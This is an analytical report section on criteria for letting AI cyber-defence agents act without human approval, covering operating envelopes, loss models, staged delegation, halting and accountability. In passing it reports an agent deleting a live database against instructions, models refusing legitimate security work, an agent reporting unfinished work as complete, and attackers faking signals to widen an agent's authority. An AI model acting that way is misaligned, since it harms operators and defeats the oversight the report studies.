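Incident records also rarely compare automated systems with people working unaided. In March 2026, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences, which could resemble the Patriot incidents, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was believed to be responsible. If a pilot fired the missiles, the incident is evidence of the mistakes that people make without an automated system to classify the target for them.

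## Criteria for letting a system act without approval

The 2023 roadmap on autonomous cyber defence called for thresholds for authorising defensive agents, according to CSET's *Report on a Page Autonomous Cyber Defense*. At least three frameworks have since proposed criteria, all of which would grant authority for particular actions or tasks instead of for a whole system. None states how often a system may be wrong and still keep that authority. An organisation can work out this error rate by comparing the expected loss from acting at once with the expected loss from asking a person first.

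### SecODD's operating envelope

The makers of a self-driving car declare the conditions in which it may drive itself, such as certain roads, weather and speeds. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, October 2026) adapts this idea to cyber defence. Its operating envelope has four dimensions: the assets a program may act on, the times when it may act, the sensitivity of the data involved, and the actions it may take. The table adapts the paper's worked example to the water plant.

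| Dimension | Inside the envelope | Outside the envelope |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Office computers, test machines | Control servers, local controllers |
| Times | Normal operation with an engineer on call | Maintenance, software migrations, backups |
| Data | Public and internal files | Customers' personal data |
| Actions | Alert, slow down traffic, isolate one machine | Revoke every account, change network rules for the whole plant |

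The program may act without approval only when all four conditions hold. It could isolate an office computer on an ordinary afternoon, but not during a migration, when thousands of files may change for harmless reasons. An intruder who knows the maintenance schedule could therefore choose to attack when the program has to wait for a person's approval.

The range of actions the program may take without approval can also expand in an emergency. For example, it might temporarily be allowed to isolate production machines if there are strong signs of ransomware and a recent check has shown that the system is intact. This would help against a real attack, but an intruder who can fake the signs could give the program more authority.

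Kang and colleagues distinguish four control states:

- Advisory: the program proposes an action and a person confirms it.
- Reversible automated: the program acts, and staff must be able to undo the action within a set time.
- High-impact automated: the program takes serious actions that people authorised in advance, and a person reviews them afterwards.
- Halt: the program stops and keeps only minimal authority.

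They also measure human oversight as the probability that a qualified person can override the program within a set time. The plant could estimate this from on-call records and how quickly staff answered earlier alarms. The estimate would cover whether somebody responds, but not whether they decide correctly. In Bono's phishing trial, analysts rejected 46% of the agent's wrong "malicious" verdicts. If the plant's engineers did equally well and responded in time in 95% of cases, they would stop only about 44% of wrong isolations.

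For high-impact automation, the organisation must also declare the operating envelope, provide for human review, obtain independent tests, keep tamper-evident logs, install safety updates on time, rehearse overrides and rollbacks, and report incidents at fixed intervals. Staff must be able to halt the system through at least two independent channels. If a rollback rehearsal fails or takes too long, the system loses its authority to act without approval until it passes a new test.

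Kang and colleagues evaluated SecODD on two invented scenarios, not in a working security operations centre. In one, a program detects mass file renaming on an important server and isolates the server, but the renaming comes from an approved data migration that the program has no information about. Customers lose a service even though the logs are complete, staff can override the program in time and the rollback works. In the other scenario, clocks drift during maintenance, so one-time login codes fail, and a program wrongly classifies the failures as an attack and locks out large numbers of legitimate users.

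As remedies, Kang and colleagues would require two independent signs of ransomware before a system is isolated and would remove the program's authority to impose mass lockouts. The scenarios illustrate how an investigator could use the framework after a failure, but they are not evidence that it prevents failures, because Kang and colleagues chose the facts of each case.

Software can enforce some of these limits. In *PocketAgents* (2026), each defensive agent has a manifest that lists what it may do, and a separate check validates its output before the system acts on it. Of 18 test runs, 13 ended in containment, four in a malformed report and one in a valid decision not to act. Like a runtime monitor, such a check enforces limits but can't determine whether a permitted isolation is justified.

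### Ghanem's five criteria

Ghanem assigns authority according to five properties of the action. The table applies them to two actions at the water plant.

| Criterion | Question | Isolating an office computer | Isolating the control server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence | How much harm would a mistake do? | Little | It could stop the plant |
| Reversibility | How quickly can staff undo it? | Within minutes | Perhaps hours, if the pumps need a restart |
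| Time-criticality | Is there too little time for a competent review? | Often | Often |
| Verifiability | Can an independent check tell whether the action is right? | Partly | Partly |
| Adversarial exposure | Can an attacker shape the inputs? | Yes | Yes |

Ghanem considers reversibility the most important of the five criteria. He cites a 2025 incident in which a coding agent deleted a live database despite an explicit instruction to change nothing. A snapshot limited the harm by making the data recoverable, and this safeguard did not depend on the agent following instructions.

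A program may act unattended only if the action, such as removing duplicate alerts, is easy to reverse, does little harm if wrong, can be checked independently and offers an attacker little influence. It may act subject to a human veto if there is no time for review and the action is either reversible or easy to verify. Actions that are harmful or hard to reverse need approval if there is time for an informed decision. Ghanem would let a program isolate a production machine subject to a veto if the organisation has tested automatic restoration. Otherwise, he would require approval.

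These rules give an unsatisfying answer in the hardest case, when a plant has no tested way to restore its control server and ransomware will spread before an engineer can review the alarm. Ghanem does not let the machine take an action outside the envelope, even when the action cannot wait. This prevents a wrong isolation, but the plant accepts the damage whenever the attack is real. Ghanem acknowledges that systems controlling physical processes need separate treatment because their actions are often irreversible.

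The framework reserves for people the tasks of deciding what the system should do, answering for the results, and halting it as a last resort. None of these requires a person to approve each action. People must also decide whether to change the envelope, retrain a model or disable a safeguard. The framework does not define "high" and "low" numerically, so two organisations could apply the same rules to the same action and reach opposite conclusions.

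### A five-level scale based on trust

Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, rely more heavily on trust. Their scale runs from Level 0, where analysts do everything, through recommendations (Level 1), action after approval (Level 2) and supervised action (Level 3) to almost full autonomy (Level 4). They calculate the appropriate autonomy for a task with a formula in which every quantity lies between 0 and 1:

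autonomy = 1 − (λ₁ × complexity + λ₂ × risk) × (1 − trust).

The λ values are weights, and trust is a weighted average of how well the system explains itself, how well it has performed and how certain it is. A system with perfect explanations, complete certainty and a performance score of only 0.7 has a trust score of 0.9 if the three parts count equally. If both λ values are 0.5, its autonomy on a task with the highest possible complexity and risk is also 0.9, which is in the range for Level 4. A system that explains itself well but has a mediocre record could therefore get almost full autonomy over the most dangerous task, and if trust reaches 1, risk has no effect on autonomy.

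Mohsin and colleagues' examples are more cautious than the formula. At Level 2, for instance, a program waits for an analyst before isolating a critical server. The formula also has no term for reversibility or the time available, which are central to the other two frameworks. It is more useful for describing how the parts of a decision relate than for setting a system's authority.

### Weighing the cost of asking

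None of these frameworks includes a way to calculate whether asking a person does more good than harm. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) proposes a general method, which compares the expected value of human and automated responses using each one's rates of misses and false alarms, the harm each outcome would cause and the probability of a real failure.

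The following simple model applies the same idea to the control server at the water plant. It is an illustration with invented figures. It uses six quantities:

- q is the chance that the alarm is true.
- h is the chance that the engineer approves isolation when the alarm is true.
- a is the chance that the engineer approves isolation when the alarm is false.
- C is the cost of isolating a healthy server.
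- D is the extra damage from a real attack while the program waits for approval.
- M is the extra damage if the engineer rejects a true alarm.

If the program acts at once, its expected loss is (1 − q)C. If it asks, the expected loss is (1 − q)aC + q[hD + (1 − h)M]. Acting at once is therefore better when

(1 − q)(1 − a)C < q[hD + (1 − h)M].

The left side is the harm from wrong isolations the engineer would have prevented, and the right side is the harm from delays and from true alarms the engineer would have rejected.

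Suppose C is $200,000, D is $20,000 and M is $500,000, and the engineer approves 95% of true alarms and 50% of false ones. If 90% of alarms are true, the left side is $10,000 and the right side is $39,600, so the program should act without approval. If only 30% are true, the left side is $70,000 and the right side is $13,200, so it should ask the engineer first. The two sides are equal when about 69% of alarms are true.

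The plant can also leave the server connected without asking anyone, which costs qM. The table compares the expected losses.

| Chance that the alarm is true | Isolate at once | Ask the engineer | Leave connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 180 | 94 | 50 |
| 30% | 140 | 83 | 150 |
| 60% | 80 | 66 | 300 |
| 90% | 20 | 50 | 450 |

Asking for approval has the lowest expected cost only when the probability that an alarm is correct is between about 18% and 69%. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) proves a similar result for a more general decision. Human review is best in a middle band of probabilities, and the band disappears if review costs too much. The detector in the earlier base-rate example would be far below the band because only 1% of its alarms are correct. Its owners would have to improve it before considering whether its actions need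 approval.

The values invented for the engineer are fairly close to those of real analysts. *SIR-Bench* (2026) reports that experienced analysts recognise about 85% to 90% of true alerts and dismiss 70% to 80% of false ones. At these rates, the break-even point would be between 60% and 70%.

If an engineer approves everything, a and h are both 1 and the left side is zero, so in this model asking the engineer only adds delay. The plant could remove the engineer, but it could also give the engineer better information about each request. The calculation compares the program with the plant's current approval process, which may be much worse than one it could have.

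The model and SecODD can also lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose the engineer answers in time in only 60% of cases at night, and the program treats silence as a refusal. The model's break-even point then falls from 69% to 38%, so the program should act alone more often. In SecODD, a low chance of human override is a reason to distrust automated action. Both are reasonable responses to an unreliable night shift, and a second engineer on call might be better than either.

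Estimates of D are especially important. *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (2026) compared ways to respond to suspicious sensor readings in simulated oilfields under 144 combinations of costs and probabilities. Waiting six hours for more evidence was cheapest in 113 of them, but the calculation assigned no cost to waiting. Deciding immediately would be better if each hour of waiting allowed additional damage equal to even 0.4% to 0.8% of the cost of a missed attack.

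If an attack does all its damage before anyone can answer a request for approval, asking is pointless, and the program should isolate the server when q is above C/(C + M), which is 29% in the example. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) uses the same formula to decide which alerts to escalate. It weights a missed attack ten times as heavily as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 9%.

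However, an attacker can lower q, the share of alarms that are true, by provoking false ones. If nine out of ten alarms are true, three extra false alarms for every ten ordinary ones reduce the share to 69%, just below the break-even point. Letting the program act without approval could then do more harm than good, even if it was justified before and nobody has changed the program.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) compares the two policies in a simulation of 73 attacks. When a person reviewed every alert, the defence contained 32 attacks, in a median time of 28.7 minutes. When a language model could isolate machines and close alerts by itself, the median fell to 8.9 minutes, but the defence contained only 17 attacks. The model took 16 actions a day, two of them against harmless activity. Requiring it to be 95% confident instead of 80% only reduced the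 wrong actions to 1.3 out of 14 a day, so its stated confidence was a poor substitute for q.

Automation made the response faster but stopped fewer attacks, partly because the model closed alerts about real attacks. An organisation might therefore let a program isolate machines but not close alerts. The size of the difference is uncertain because the reviewers were simulated, with realistic delays but apparently no mistakes.

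### Delegating authority in stages

None of the three frameworks sets out every step from making recommendations to operating unattended, together with the evidence each step requires. The table shows a possible sequence based on their criteria and the experiments on approvers.

| Stage | What the program does | Evidence needed before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Records what it would have done | The share of its alarms that are true, the attacks it misses, and its results against testers who know how it works |
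| Human approval | Proposes actions and waits | The share of planted false proposals that engineers reject, the share of true ones they approve, and how long they take |
| Human veto | Acts unless someone stops it | The share of wrong actions that engineers stop or reverse in time, including at night |
| Unattended operation | Acts alone within its envelope | Regular audits of what it did and what it ignored, for as long as it keeps this authority |

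Shadow mode provides an estimate of q, and the approval stage provides a, h and the delay that determines D. The amount of evidence needed depends on the costs. In the water-plant example, nine consecutive true alarms would support the claim that q is above 69%, if the alarms were independent. Showing a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would take far more evidence, about 30,000 decisions, whereas the break-even point allows many wrong isolations. But a plant that faces only a few real intrusions a year might wait years for nine true alarms.

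Shadow mode also doesn't show the effects of acting, such as complaints about an isolated machine or an intruder changing tactics in response. The program may not be able to carry out what it recommends. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) found that language models refused 43.8% of legitimate requests to harden a system and 34.3% of requests to analyse malware, because these resemble requests from attackers. A person can rephrase a refused request, but an unattended agent might leave the system exposed and report the task as complete. Newer models may refuse less often, but before the veto stage the plant should still run the actions on spare machines and check those machines instead of relying on the program's report.

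Mohsin and colleagues describe one attempt at gradual delegation. They gave defenders a language-model assistant called CyberAlly in exercises on a simulated port, where attackers targeted depth sensors, a conveyor belt and an autonomous train. At first, analysts checked all its output. Later, it could isolate computers and block addresses under supervision, and analysts reversed some unintended blocks. The average response time fell from eight hours to 90 minutes, and the share of alarms that were false fell from 70% to 35%.

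These are large improvements, but CyberAlly received more autonomy as the analysts' trust in it grew, without having to pass a test. Mohsin and colleagues call its misclassifications rare but don't give a rate. The exercise provides stronger evidence that an assistant can speed up a team than that this team gave CyberAlly the right amount of authority.

Different actions can remain at different stages indefinitely, so the program might block email without approval but always need approval to act on the control server. Current systems broadly follow this pattern. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) finds that progress has centred on coordinating routine work, and that letting agents act without causing cascading or irreversible failures is still an open problem.

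### When the program should lose its authority

A model update is the clearest reason to withdraw authority, because the old evidence comes from a different version. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a design for security operations centres, requires every update to pass a test showing that it still detects a minimum share of attacks. Ghanem proposes that the organisation remeasure how much the program's errors overlap with its checker's whenever either changes.

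SecODD also treats a late safety update as a reason to withdraw authority, so refusing updates does not solve the problem. The plant could keep using the old version for a limited time while the new one runs in shadow mode on the same data. If the update fixes a serious flaw, the program could return to the approval stage until the new version has passed its tests.

A system can also lose its authority to act without any change to its program. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) describes a system that may decide transactions automatically only while recent audits support it, and counts the age of the audits against the permitted risk. On one set of transactions, the evidence was sufficient 25.4% of the time when audit results arrived immediately, but only 2.9% of the time when they arrived seven periods late. Fraud teams audit many transactions and eventually learn which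 were fraudulent. Operators of a water plant have far fewer cases and may never learn the truth about some of them, so a rule this strict might almost never let their program act.

Other reasons to withdraw authority include a failed rollback, an override that nobody answered, repeated false alarms on the same kind of machine, and missing information about maintenance. The plant should set the limits before it grants authority. Otherwise, after an expensive false isolation, staff may be tempted to switch off a program whose average results are still good, and after a quiet year they may overlook a slow decline.

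Staff also need a way to stop the program immediately. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has advised that AI agents need an emergency shutdown. Its designers must decide what happens to restrictions already in place. Ghanem recommends blocks that expire automatically, which makes mistakes easier to reverse. But *BlueSTAR* (2026) notes that if an attacker has stolen an administrator's password, lifting the restriction early lets the attacker back in, while keeping it disrupts legitimate work. The program can contain this attack but cannot safely end it, so it has to hand over to a person with enough information to do so. Halting the program should therefore leave existing blocks in place until someone has reviewed them, unless a block is itself stopping the pumps.

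### The argument from speed

Supporters of unattended operation argue that people are too slow. TNO (2025), a Dutch research organisation, writes that attacks increasingly happen at machine speed while the response is still mostly at human speed. Attackers also have less reason to seek approval. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports that all of the offensive systems it reviewed could carry out some actions by themselves, compared with 85.7% of the defensive ones, which mostly handled lower-risk tasks.

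*Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) uses the term "governance latency gap" for situations in which safe operation requires action before any person could authorise it. Its example is an electricity grid that must isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds to prevent a chain of failures. Waiting for more evidence is not a solution either. *BlueSTAR* argues that by the time a defender is certain, the attacker has usually moved on. In the loss model, waiting raises q but also raises D.

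These are good reasons for automatic action, but weaker reasons for letting a learned component choose the action. Electrical relays with fixed settings already disconnect faulty equipment within a fraction of a second. Yazdinejad and colleagues exclude programs that follow fixed playbooks from their definition of agentic defence, although such programs can be just as fast. Even in their invented substation scenario, the defence needs a person to operate physical switches or change the relays' protection logic, though it may block traffic and isolate parts of the network on its own.

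Ghanem replies to the argument from speed by moving the human decision earlier. A person defines in advance which fast, reversible actions the program may take, and staff audit a sample of them afterwards. This works for attacks that somebody foresaw, but less well in new situations, such as the SecODD scenario where the program had no information about a migration.

### Accountability, irreversible force and shared failures

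Critics of unattended operation object that nobody can properly be held responsible for its mistakes. If a program wrongly isolates a substation, no operator made that decision, and responsibility is spread among the designers, suppliers and owners. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) describe a "legal attribution gap" in which current technical protocols can show that an agent had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. They argue that a responsible director could not deploy such an agent without limits on its authority and a way to revoke that authority.

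A human approver does not necessarily close this gap. An engineer who confirms a one-line request at three in the morning is easy to blame but may have had little chance to judge it correctly. The manager who set the program's envelope had more time and more evidence, and could reasonably answer for its actions. SecODD offers investigators a score for this purpose:

L is the sum of three terms: α if the action was outside the envelope, β times the chance that there would be no timely override, and γ if the organisation broke one of the seven conditions.

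Policymakers choose the weights α, β and γ. A higher score means that the organisation that deployed the program bears more of the responsibility. The score measures the care the organisation took, not the harm it caused, so a program could stop a city's water supply and still score zero if it stayed inside a badly chosen envelope. Someone must therefore also be accountable for the choice of envelope.

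The objection is stronger for force that cannot be undone. If the loss model assigned a mistaken action a loss of 100,000 instead of 200, an alarm would need a 99.9% probability of being true before the program could act alone. Showing this would take about 3,400 independent alarms, all of them true. Many people would also refuse to assign a numerical loss to a death, or would want a human to decide whatever the tests showed. The usual reply is that waiting can also cause irreversible harm, as it can for a ship under missile attack. This supports automatic defence against incoming missiles better than it supports automatic attacks on people, because an attacking force can more often wait safely.

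Cyber defence can cross a similar line if a program strikes back at the attacker's computers. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous cyber capabilities and international law* warns that automatic "hack-backs" with effects in other countries would be lawful only if the program could make complex legal and factual judgements. The computers it struck might belong to a hospital that the attacker had also broken into. Excluding all such actions from the operating envelope is much easier than teaching a program when they are lawful.

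The remaining objection is that the program and its safeguards may fail together. If several AI models check one another's work, an attacker who finds a weakness they share can get past all of them. Ghanem therefore wants something outside the models to have the power to halt the system. A person or a simple watchdog with fixed rules can trigger the halt, but a person must choose the rules and decide whether to rely on them. A human approver counts as outside the models only if they have access to information that doesn't come from the models, such as the raw logs or the server itself.
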